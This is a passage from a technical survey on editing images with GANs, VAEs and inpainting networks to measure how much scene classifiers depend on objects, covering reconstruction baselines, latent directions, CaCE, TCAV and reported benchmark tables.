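StyleGAN's bedrooms still had too few doors, wardrobes and people. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the generator left out people, who are more common than fountains in the church photographs. The paper leaves the reason open.

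A low count may mean either that the generator leaves people out or that it draws them so badly that the segmenter misses them. To find out which, the team inverted photographs that contained the missing classes. The reconstructions showed the scene as if nobody had been standing there, with no smeared or half-formed people. The generators changed other things into something they could draw. In a photograph of a dining room, the bedroom generator made a table with a white tablecloth look like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator sometimes kept the overall shape of a building but lost its architectural style.

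If the generator's later layers cannot reproduce a person from any activations, the whole generator cannot either, because every picture it draws passes through those layers. A failed reconstruction does not prove that the later layers are incapable, since the search might have missed the right activations. Its accuracy of over 99% makes that unlikely, but the team measured this on generated images, and the search stays close to the encoder's guess, which may be worse for an unusual photograph. The pixel counts, which do not depend on inversion, point to the same classes.

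### Comparing the edit with the reconstruction

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a church, with a group of people outside, at 0.90 for "church". The reconstruction has lost the people and some texture in the stone, and it scores 0.75. The experimenter now removes the door, and the score falls to 0.70. Measured from the photograph, removing the door appears to cost 0.20. But 0.15 of that was gone before anyone touched the door. With x for the photograph, x_r for the reconstruction, x_e for the edited picture and f for the classifier's score,

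f(x) − f(x_e) = [f(x) − f(x_r)] + [f(x_r) − f(x_e)].

The first bracket is the effect of reconstruction error and the second is the effect of the edit. The test should therefore compare the edited image with the reconstruction, never with the original photograph.

An experimenter who adapts the generator to the photograph should produce the baseline through the same training, with the same region marked but the activations unedited. Otherwise, the edited picture has a redrawn patch of wall around the missing door while the baseline has the original wall, and this difference may affect the score.

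The rule keeps reconstruction error out of the measured effect, but both pictures still contain that error, so the result describes how the classifier responds to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction had scored 0.05, removing the door could hardly have lowered the score further, even if the classifier relied on the door in the photograph. Experimenters should therefore report the first bracket too, because a large value is a reason to doubt that the second bracket applies to the photograph.

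### Moving along a latent direction

Switching units on and off in one region suits objects such as doors. Indoor lighting or untidiness affects most of a picture, and for such concepts researchers usually move the latent vector as a whole. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, find the direction to move in as follows:

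1. Draw 500,000 random latent vectors and generate an image from each.
2. Score every image for the concept, say "indoor lighting", with an existing classifier.
3. Take the vectors of the 2,000 highest-scoring and the 2,000 lowest-scoring images.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
5. Take the boundary's normal n, the direction at right angles to it, and scale it to length 1.

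The edit is then z′ = z + λn. A positive λ increases the indoor lighting in the picture, and a negative λ reduces it. For a photograph, z comes from inversion.

A boundary is not enough to show that the generator can vary the concept. In a bedroom generator, even the boundary that separated its two groups worst, the one for "railroad", was right 72.3% of the time, because the scoring classifier gives some bedrooms a higher railroad score than others although none contains a railroad. Yang and colleagues therefore take 1,000 new vectors, move each by λ = 2 and score the images again. With F for the concept's score and K = 1,000, they compute

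Δs = (1/K) Σₖ max(F(G(zₖ + λn)) − F(G(zₖ)), 0).

For bedrooms, this ranked "wood" and "indoor lighting" near the top and removed "enclosed area", which is true of every bedroom and cannot be changed by the generator. The formula counts rises in the score and ignores falls, so a direction that moved the score up and down at random would also have a value above zero. The ranking of concepts is therefore more informative than any single value, and comparing the values with those for random directions would help interpret them.

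When the edits are used to test a classifier, that classifier should not also supply the scores in step 2. Otherwise, the direction would be chosen to change the classifier's score, and the resulting change in the image might have little to do with what people mean by lighting.

### Projecting out a second concept

Moving along the direction for one concept often changes another. For example, if rooms with bright lamps tend to have dark windows in the training photographs, a step towards "indoor lighting" could also turn day into night. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) remove the second effect by projection in *InterFaceGAN*. They worked on faces, but the geometry is the same for scenes.

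In their model, a concept's score is proportional to nᵀz, the distance of z from the concept's boundary. Moving z along n₁ therefore changes the second concept in proportion to n₁ᵀn₂. To prevent this, they subtract the part of n₁ that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

For example, a latent space with two dimensions could have n₁ = (1, 0) for indoor lighting and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for night outside the window.

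- The overlap is n₁ᵀn₂ = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The part to subtract is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).
- The new direction is (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48).

Moving by the new vector changes the distance from the night boundary by 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, as intended. The distance from the lighting boundary changes by 0.64, compared with 1 for the original direction. To get the full change in lighting, the experimenter must multiply the new vector by 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Since the new vector's length before scaling is 0.8, the total move is 1.25 instead of 1.

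The extra distance grows as the two directions become more alike. With an overlap of 0.99, the move must be about seven times as long. Shen and colleagues calculate that in a space of 512 dimensions, fewer than one random vector in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. A move of seven units would therefore usually end where the generator had almost no training. Projection works for moderately related concepts but fails for two that nearly coincide. It also keeps a concept unchanged only if someone has named it and fitted a boundary for it, and only as far as a flat boundary describes it.

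### Layout, objects and lighting at different layers

StyleGAN offers another way to limit an edit. It turns the latent vector z into a second vector w, also of 512 numbers, and every layer computes its own style values from w. An experimenter can therefore apply a step at only some layers. A Progressive GAN does not allow this, because its latent vector enters only at the first layer.

Yang and colleagues applied the steps for different concepts to each layer of a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They measured layout by the position of the line where two walls meet. Of the 14 layers, the first two affected layout most, the next four objects, the next six attributes such as lighting, and the last two colour. They also showed edited pictures to 20 people and asked which layers worked best for each kind of edit. The answers matched the measurements 95% of the time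 for layout, 90% for objects, 85% for attributes and 75% for colour.

Limiting an edit to certain layers can prevent unwanted changes. When the team increased "indoor lighting" at all layers, the furniture changed as well. Applying the same step only at the six attribute layers made the lamps brighter without changing the furniture. The choice of layer can even override the choice of direction. At the first two layers, steps towards different objects, lighting or colours all changed the layout.

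The team edited 500 living room images towards "bedroom" and compared the objects before and after to see what distinguishes one kind of room from another. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed, as did a lamp in one example, but sofas became beds and pillows. When the images were edited further towards "dining room", the beds became tables and chairs. Because a step towards "bedroom" replaces several objects at once, an experimenter who sees a classifier's answer change cannot tell from that edit whether the new bed or the missing sofa caused it.

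Picking the right layers does not separate concepts that belong to the same layers. Changing the layout hardly affected any attribute, but increasing indoor lighting also changed "natural lighting". The measurements also depend on other networks. The layout estimator works only indoors, and an inaccurate attribute classifier produces a poor boundary. All of these edits were made to generated scenes, so applying them to photographs again raises the problem of inversion.

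### Faithful reconstruction against easy editing

The more numbers an inversion method can set, the more closely it can match a photograph. A StyleGAN for images 1,024 pixels wide normally receives one vector w of 512 numbers, repeated at 18 inputs. If the method can choose a different w for each input, it can set 9,216 numbers (18 × 512). Some methods also set the activations of a middle layer, which can have 512 × 64 × 64, or about 2.1 million, values. But during training the generator made images from ordinary w vectors, so the directions that researchers find for those vectors may not work with the other values these methods can choose.

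An inverted image can look almost identical to the original and still edit badly. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) show this in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* with a car that StyleGAN had generated from an ordinary w. They inverted the picture into separate vectors and got a car that looked almost the same, but edits that had worked on the first car warped the body of the second.

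They then compared two encoders. The first was trained only to match the photograph closely. The second also had to keep the vectors for different layers similar to one another and within the range of ordinary ones. On horses, the first encoder's squared error was 0.11 and the second's was 0.16. In one picture, the first encoder preserved the saddle but drew an unrealistic head. When 87 people were asked which of two edited pictures was more realistic, they chose the second encoder's picture in 86.5% of comparisons for horses, 85.7% for faces and 81.7% for cars.

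People judging realism would not object to a missing saddle, but it might change a classifier's output. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction, instead of the original photograph, solves part of this problem because the saddle is missing from both. For many tests, a slightly inaccurate reconstruction that edits cleanly is therefore the better choice, unless the lost detail is what the experimenter wants to study.

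Later methods try to get both. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) first finds a w that roughly matches the photograph, then holds it fixed and trains the generator's weights until the match is close. This resembles the adaptation for GANPaint, except that it changes the weights themselves. The search for w still involves the same trade-off. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that more search steps gave a closer match but made the result harder to edit, perhaps because the vector had become too specific to one picture.

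Bobkov, Titov and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Details*, use a middle layer's activations for detail and ordinary vectors for the edit. Their method, StyleFeatureEditor, first edits a rough reconstruction and records how the middle layer's activations change. A trained network then makes the corresponding change to the detailed activations. The table shows part of their comparison on faces, including StyleRes, a 2023 method that also sets middle-layer activations. LPIPS uses a trained network to measure how different two pictures are. Lower is better in every column.

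| Method | LPIPS | Squared error | FID after adding glasses | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder of Tov and colleagues | 0.199 | 0.047 | 119.4 | 0.034 |
| StyleRes | 0.076 | 0.013 | 73.1 | 0.063 |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.085 | 0.008 | 78.1 | 124 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | 0.019 | 0.002 | 73.1 | 0.070 |

The editing column reports FID, which depends on the quality of both the edit and the reconstruction. The trade-off can therefore still hold even though the encoder built for editing has the worst editing score. Tov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a method that reproduces every face perfectly and adds a realistic beard to every man. The FID gets worse even though each picture looks real.

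Bobkov and colleagues provided a better test of the trade-off by leaving out the network that changes the detailed activations. LPIPS improved from 0.019 to 0.016, but the edits stopped working. When an edit fails, as with the half-removed trees, a classifier's score may hardly change for that reason alone, so someone has to check that the concept changed before interpreting the score.

Diffusion models need inversion too, and the error can build up over many steps. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) derives a bound in which each step can multiply the errors from earlier steps. If each of 50 steps enlarged an error by 5%, the final error would be more than 11 times the first. Recent methods avoid much of this by storing the information needed to reverse each step. *DirectEdit* (2026) reports that its remaining error comes only from the network that compresses images before editing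 and expands them afterwards. For all its measurements, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses an inversion that stores a noise map for every step and returns the input exactly if nothing is edited.

With exact inversion, the reconstruction is identical to the photograph, so the first bracket in the equation above is zero, but the second can still contain leakage. The 2026 paper on visual foundation models describes the separation between what its edit changes and what it preserves as an empirical result, without a guarantee. Some methods also still face the trade-off. *SSI-DM* (2026) skips the unstable part of the inversion near the finished image. Skipping too little leaves visible artefacts, but the bound on the reconstruction error grows with the amount skipped, so the method uses a value in between.

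## Measuring how much a scene classifier depends on an object

A good edit gives an experimenter a fair pair of pictures to compare. To measure how much a scene classifier depends on trees, the experimenter must also decide where to intervene, which scores to compare and how to average them. The experimenter can either switch off the units inside the classifier that respond to trees or remove the trees from the photographs. These two methods can give opposite answers about the same network.

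### Switching off units in the classifier

The ski resort experiment of 2020 took place inside the classifier, a network called VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers that had learned from 1.8 million photographs. Bau and colleagues tested the 512 units of the last convolutional layer in four steps:

1. Switch off one unit at every position, without retraining the rest of the network.
2. Measure how well the network now tells ski resorts from other scenes in the training photographs.
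3. Repeat this for every unit, and rank the units by the damage.
4. Switch off the highest-ranked units together, and measure accuracy on photographs the network has never processed.

Ski resorts and all other scenes count equally in this accuracy, so guessing scores 50%.

| Units switched off | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important (snow, mountains, houses, trees) | 64.0% | not given |
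| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

After the 20 units most important for ski resorts were removed, the network could barely recognise a ski resort but did almost as well as before on the other classes. Keeping only those 20 units lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 3.7 points and removed nearly all its ability to recognise the other classes. The same pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

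This is causal evidence, because only the units changed. It shows that the network's ability to recognise one kind of scene depends on a few units, and that the most important ones for ski resorts match things a person would also look for. It doesn't show how the network would score a ski resort without trees.

Switching off a "tree" unit differs from removing the trees from a photograph, partly because a unit only roughly matches an object. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if the two had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 4%. Their airplane unit alone could tell photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy. Switching off the tree unit removes its response to everything that activates it, which may include things other than trees. The trees are still in the photograph, and other units still respond to their edges, colour and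 shadows. Removing the trees would change all of those activations.

The four units were turned off together, so the test can't show how much of the 17.4-point drop in accuracy was due to trees and how much to snow. Accuracy also misses changes in the classifier's scores that don't change its answer. If its score for "ski resort" fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier might still give the right answer, and the test would record no effect.

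In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of intervention directly. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. To find the direction for "sea", they used CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space, and averaged its vectors for several captions about the sea. To erase the sea, they altered a picture's internal vector until its cosine with the sea direction was zero. They searched for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changed the network's answer. For some pictures of ships, the set was "sea" and "freight".

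They then used a diffusion model to remove the sea and the freight from the pictures themselves, and to replace the sea with a white background, dirt or grass. They edited other concepts in pictures of deer, cars and frogs in the same way. The classifiers still correctly labelled 96% of the edited pictures.

When Canizales and colleagues measured the activations for the edited pictures, they still found the removed concepts. They conclude that the networks infer the sea from its context, such as the ship. Another possibility is that the direction for "sea" partly encodes ships, since the two often appear together, so erasing it also removes some of the evidence for the ship. Either way, someone using only the internal test would have concluded that the networks needed the sea, but the edited pictures suggest that they mostly did not.

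### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define a measure for the other kind of test, in which the picture changes. Their Causal Concept Effect, or CaCE, starts from a model of how a picture comes about. Let C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ be concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let I be the image:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

The two ε terms represent chance. The function h determines which concepts occur together, and g turns them into pixels. In the corresponding graph, arrows run from each concept to the image and from the image to the classifier's output f(I). No arrow runs directly from a concept to the output, so trees can affect the score only through the image. The concepts may also share causes, which is the source of the confounding. For example, a city that lays out a park tends to provide both trees and a lawn.

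An intervention, written do(C₀ = 1), forces C₀ to 1 and leaves the other concepts as h made them. The effect of the concept on the classifier is then

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

This is the average causal effect from the experiments on tree units, with a classifier's score in place of a count of tree pixels. Without the "do", the formula becomes the ordinary conditional difference, which compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't.

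A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a classifier scores every picture with a lawn at 0.9 for "park" and every picture without one at 0.1, whether or not it contains trees. Half of the pictures have trees. Lawns appear in 80% of the pictures with trees and 20% of those without.

- Pictures with trees average 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- Pictures without trees average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
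- The conditional difference is 0.48.

Adding a tree to every picture doesn't change which half of the pictures have lawns, so the average score is 0.5. Removing every tree also gives an average of 0.5. The CaCE is therefore zero, which is right for a classifier that ignores trees.

The CaCE value also depends on g, the process that makes the pictures, so it describes the classifier and that process together. A classifier may respond differently to a photograph of a street with a car on it than to a photograph of an empty street with a cut-out car pasted in.

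### Whether everything else can stay fixed

The definition assumes that one concept can change while the rest stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a scene cannot gain "night" and keep "midday". A subtler problem arises when one concept causes another. An editor that removes a tree but keeps its shadow follows the definition but produces a physically impossible image.

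*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues that an intervention should follow the causal graph among the concepts, so that whatever depends on the tree changes with it. An editing method from *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) applies this using a model that handles both images and text. The model proposes a change, predicts which other concepts would change as a result, describes each in a short phrase such as "wet road", and then writes the instruction for editing the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) does not model how attributes affect one another and lists this as future work.

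Whether to erase a tree's shadow along with the tree depends on what is being measured. Erasing only the tree isolates the classifier's response to the tree itself, while erasing both predicts how the score would change if someone felled the tree. An audit of whether a classifier uses trees needs the first measurement, as long as the leftover shadow does not disturb the classifier more than the missing tree does.

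### TCAV and the coloured bars

TCAV, the method that gave colour a score of 1.0 for a network that ignored it, comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs no edited pictures. To measure how much stripes matter for the label "zebra", it works like this:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
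3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture x of a zebra, compute how the zebra score h would change if the activations a(x) moved a tiny step along v: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

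Random pictures also produce a vector v, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The final step counts signs and ignores sizes, so a score of 1.0 means that a step towards the concept would raise the class score for every picture, however slightly. An irrelevant concept should score around 0.5, whereas no effect on the CaCE scale is 0. These differences matter for Goyal and colleagues' comparisons on the coloured bars, some of which appear below. The true effect comes from recolouring each bar and running the network again.

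| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Reading the first row as an error of 0.76 would be unfair, because the scales differ. But TCAV still failed to distinguish the network that relied heavily on colour, trained at 99% against 1%, from the one that ignored it, trained at 90% against 10%. Colour got a TCAV score of 1.0 for both.

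Goyal and colleagues attribute the error to the correlation between colour and class, and the third step suggests how it could arise. If most of the green examples are vertical, the boundary that best separates green from red will also partly separate vertical from horizontal. A step along v then moves the network's representation of a bar towards vertical, which raises the score for "vertical" even though colour has no effect on that score.

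Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found the same fault using pictures of coloured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red, though they also came in other colours. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave a high score to red as well as to stripes and triangles. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably did not need the colour. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose as the two concepts became more closely associated in the training data, and came close to a vector's similarity with itself when they always appeared together.

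Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also co-wrote the paper on CaCE, so the two papers don't come from opposing camps. The original TCAV paper includes a controlled test. Kim and colleagues printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions of varying reliability. To find out which networks relied on the caption, they tested them on photographs without one. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. But in the example pictures for the caption concept, the team had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which broke the link between the word and the object. The test therefore shows that TCAV can work when the examples separate the concepts, which examples taken from biased data don't do.

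Later work mostly tries to fix the examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking them all from a single class. For the bars, this would mean comparing green vertical bars with red vertical bars, so that orientation could not help separate the groups. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking how similar the vectors for related concepts are and computing vectors at several layers, since in their tests a cross counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next. They say these faults are no reason to abandon the vectors. The best method for computing the vectors is also unsettled, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lists alternatives to the usual linear classifier, including the difference between the two groups' averages.

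None of these remedies helps if two concepts always appear together in the available pictures. An image editor trained on the same pictures has a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues admit that theirs might add cars when instructed to add bicycles.

### Bathrooms and showers

Their editor is a variational autoencoder (VAE), not a GAN. Its encoder turns a picture into a range of likely latent vectors, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into a picture. It learns mainly by redrawing its training pictures and has no discriminator. In this version, the encoder and decoder also receive the picture's class and a label for the concept, 1 for present and 0 for absent. To add or remove the concept, they decode the picture's latent vector with the other label.

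Goyal and colleagues use it to estimate the CaCE in two ways. For the decoder estimate, they draw a random latent vector, decode it once with the concept and once without, and take the difference between the classifier's two scores. For the estimate from given images, they encode an existing picture, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the result's score with the original's. They average both estimates over many pictures. An audit of real photographs would normally use the second method.

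To check the estimates against a known answer, the team cut an object out of a COCO photograph and pasted it, always at the same size and in the same place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. Because they had every scene with and without the object, they could compute its true effect exactly.

The experiment used bathrooms and showers because the classifier confused these classes most. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the network learned to ignore the object, so the true effect was zero. The classifier was a ResNet-50, trained first on 365 kinds of place and then to tell bathrooms from showers. In each version of the dataset, the object appeared in a different share of the bathrooms and showers. The table gives the object's effect on the score for "bathroom".

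| Object in bathrooms | Object in showers | True effect | Decoder estimate | Estimate from given images | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

The object had a large effect on the classifier whenever it was a good clue to the class. At 99% against 1%, adding it to a scene raised the score for "bathroom" by 0.694 on average. In every row, the decoder estimate was within 0.07 of the truth, while the conditional difference was 0.10 to 0.19 too high.

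The estimate from given images, which is the closest to an audit, was the least accurate where confounding was strongest. At 99% against 1%, it was 0.345, about half the true effect, so an auditor relying on the edited images would have correctly concluded that the object mattered but greatly underestimated how much. In that row and the one for 95% against 5%, the conditional difference, which involves no editing, was closer to the true effect.

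One possible cause is reconstruction error, since the procedure does not use an unedited reconstruction as its baseline. Suppose a bathroom scores 0.9 with the object and would score 0.2 without it. If redrawing the scene blurs it and makes the classifier less certain, the edited picture might score 0.5. The measured effect would then be 0.4 instead of 0.7. The paper does not test this explanation.

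Some of the evidence is against this explanation. The decoder estimate uses only decoder pictures and is close to the true effect, so these pictures cannot make the classifier uncertain in general. A constant shift in the scores would not explain the result either. If every redrawn picture scored 0.1 too low, the measured effect would be 0.1 too high for pictures that start with the object and 0.1 too low for pictures that start without it. At 99% against 1%, the two groups are about equally large, assuming equal numbers of bathrooms and showers, so these errors would cancel. The coloured bars are also much easier to redraw than bathrooms, yet the same estimate did no better on them, giving 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58 and 0.04 where it was 0.39.

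An incomplete edit would explain the numbers at least as well. The encoder computes the latent vector from the picture, so the vector may still contain information about the object, and the decoder may draw part of the object regardless of the label. A random latent vector contains no such information, which would explain why the decoder estimate avoids the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) gives a general reason to expect this difference, which is that changing one attribute of a given image is harder than generating new images with that attribute, because everything else in the given image has to stay the same.

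One could distinguish the two explanations with little effort by redrawing each picture with its original label and scoring it. If the score moves towards the middle even without an edit, the redrawing is the cause. If it does not move, the edit itself is failing.

The estimate from given images was close to the truth for handwritten digits in 13 possible colours. It was off by no more than 0.005, though the true effects were themselves no larger than 0.094. Editing the digits with a VAE that had convolutional layers gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the truth than using one without them. A large classifier depended more on the digits' colour than a simple one with two convolutional layers, so the extra capacity did not prevent it from using the shortcut.

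Goyal and colleagues used a GAN only as a reference, in a test on photographs of celebrities. The classifier sorted faces into men and women, and the concept was blonde hair. No true effect was available, so they recoloured the hair with StarGAN, a network that changes chosen attributes of a given face. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the effect measured with StarGAN was 0.523. The VAE's estimate from given images was 0.513, and its decoder estimate was 0.585.

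Here the estimate that was off by half earlier looks like the better one. But the StarGAN figure also comes from comparing original photographs with edited ones. If that comparison makes effects look too small, the two estimates could agree and still both be too small. StarGAN produces more realistic faces than a VAE, which is a reason to trust its figure, but that figure is also an estimate and could be wrong.

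### Two diagnostic tests

The true effect is known only in such experiments, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the editor. In the positive test, the concept is the class label. Changing a digit from a 3 to a 7 should have a large effect on a digit classifier, and if it doesn't, the editor is too weak to be useful. In the null test, they give each picture a dummy concept with probability 0.5. This concept is unrelated to the digits, so its effect should be close to zero.

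For the coloured digits, they report 0.152 on the positive test and 0.003 on the null test. The maximum is only 0.2 because they average the change over all ten classes. If the classifier moves from complete certainty in "3" to complete certainty in "7", two of the ten scores change by 1 and the other eight stay at 0, so the average change is 0.2.

Goyal and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee that an estimate is correct, while failing suggests that it is substantially wrong. There is reason to put even less weight on a pass. The positive test checks whether the editor can produce a large change, but not whether it changes only what it should, so an editor that redrew the whole picture as another digit, in another colour and handwriting, would do very well. The null test can miss leakage between concepts that tend to occur together, where leakage is most likely. It uses a random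 dummy concept, which has no tendency to occur with any other, so an editor that always added a bath mat along with a bathtub could still pass.

The digits were also the dataset on which both estimates were already accurate, so results on them cannot show whether the tests would detect an estimate that is wrong by half, as it was for the bathrooms. A more demanding null test would use a concept that is strongly correlated with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore. The bars with 90% and 10% red are such a case. For ordinary photographs, an experimenter could train a classifier on data from which the correlation has been removed and check that the editor finds no effect.

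### Later estimators

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, examine a problem with comparing an original to an edited version, though for text. They study how much a property such as positive sentiment affects the scores that reward models give to a language model's answers. A language model rewrites each answer to change the sentiment, but it also tends to correct typing errors, so the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling.

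Their solution is to rewrite twice. A positive answer becomes negative, and the negative version becomes positive again. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both have corrected spelling, so the spelling no longer affects the difference. Applied to pictures, with E(x, 0) for removing an object and E(x, 1) for adding it, the effect for a picture x that contains the object would be

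f(E(E(x, 0), 1)) − f(E(x, 0)).

For example, a bathroom picture might score 0.90 with the object, 0.50 after the editor removes it and 0.78 after the editor puts it back. The usual comparison gives an effect of 0.40 (0.90 − 0.50). Using the double edit as the baseline gives 0.28 (0.78 − 0.50), which leaves 0.12 attributable to the editing. The advantage of this baseline over a plain reconstruction is that both pictures being compared have been edited.

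Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the concept. Both conditions are less plausible for images. Removing an object requires generating the floor behind it, while adding one requires generating the object itself, so the two edits will probably introduce different errors. Effects also stop adding up when a classifier's score is already close to 0 or 1. If the editor leaves half of the object behind, editing twice will not reveal it.

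The same paper distinguishes between the effect of removing a property from texts that have it and the effect of adding it to texts that lack it. Goyal and colleagues average over both. Separate figures for the bathrooms might have shown whether the VAE was failing to remove the object or to add it.

Much of the other work that builds on CaCE also concerns text, where people can write the edited version. *CEBaB* (2022) computes the effect from pairs of texts that differ in one concept. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses such human-written pairs to score explanation methods that are given only the original text and a description of the change. *LIBERTy* (2026) defines the effect for a single text by holding the chance terms fixed while the concept changes. The VAE has to approximate this condition when it reuses a picture's latent vector.

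For pictures, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) replaces the VAE with diffusion models that follow written instructions, and changes a property in steps instead of switching it on or off. This could reveal that a classifier responds to the first few trees in a park but not to additional ones, which a single comparison would miss. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and people can check the edited pictures for failures. The paper also mentions an alternative to editing: collecting new data by making the change in the world. Photographing a bathroom before and after carrying an object into it gives a pair with no reconstruction error, but few concepts in a scene are as easy to move.

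## Removing objects and replacing backgrounds in photographs

An inpainting network can remove an object from a photograph, which is useful because the scene can rarely be photographed again without the object. The network takes in a photograph with a hole in it and generates only the missing part, leaving every other pixel unchanged. Inverting a GAN redraws the whole picture and can introduce errors anywhere in it, whereas inpainting can introduce errors only inside the filled hole. Inpainting is therefore better suited to cluttered photographs, such as street scenes.

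### The smallest region that decides the answer

Chang and colleagues, whose comparison of six fills favoured the GAN, used inpainting to make a new kind of heatmap. Their program doesn't start from a named object. It searches for one of two regions:

- The smallest deletion region is the smallest set of pixels whose replacement makes the class score fall.
- The smallest supporting region is the smallest set of original pixels that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else.

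If p is the classifier's probability for the class, the score is s = log p − log(1 − p). The search for a deletion region minimises the average of

s + λ · (number of pixels replaced),

and the search for a supporting region minimises the average of

−s + λ · (number of pixels kept).

The constant λ sets the price of each pixel. There are far too many possible regions to try them all, so the program gives each cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability and adjusts the probabilities:

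1. Start every probability at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks according to the probabilities.
3. Fill the holes with the inpainter and score the resulting pictures.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent and return to step 2, for 300 batches in all.

This takes about a minute per picture, and the final probabilities are the heatmap.

Searching for deletion regions gave messier maps. Chang's team suspect that this search is too easy, because any change that raises one of the 999 other classes will lower the score, and adversarial examples work the same way. They therefore used supporting regions for their main comparisons. A supporting region shows which pixels are enough for the classifier, but not which ones are necessary. If a goose's head and body are each enough on their own, the map may mark only the head.

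The fill strongly affects the map. Unnatural fills scatter the important pixels, perhaps because their edges activate the classifier's early layers. The team also compared the fills on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with two measures, both based on the smallest box around all the important pixels, and lower scores are better on both. The localisation error is the share of boxes that do not match a box drawn by a person. The saliency metric crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop and computes log(area of the box) − log(probability of the class), so it is low when the box is small and the classifier can still recognise the object in it.

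| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN fill has the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error, which is close to the 59.7% that results from treating the whole picture as the box. Both results make sense if the maps are very compact, since a box around a bird's head overlaps too little with a box around the whole bird to count as correct. The saliency metric seems more relevant for explaining a classifier, because a classifier doesn't need to use the whole bird.

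In another test, the team replaced pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the score fell. The GAN maps needed the fewest replacements, but the test filled the holes with the same GAN, which may have favoured those maps. The maps made with a VAE or with nearby pixels had no such advantage, and they also did better than the maps made with blur or random colour.

These maps can show that a model depends on context. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map included part of the net around the fish. Finding out how much such an object matters requires removing it without changing the rest of the picture.

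### Erasing an object without attacking the classifier

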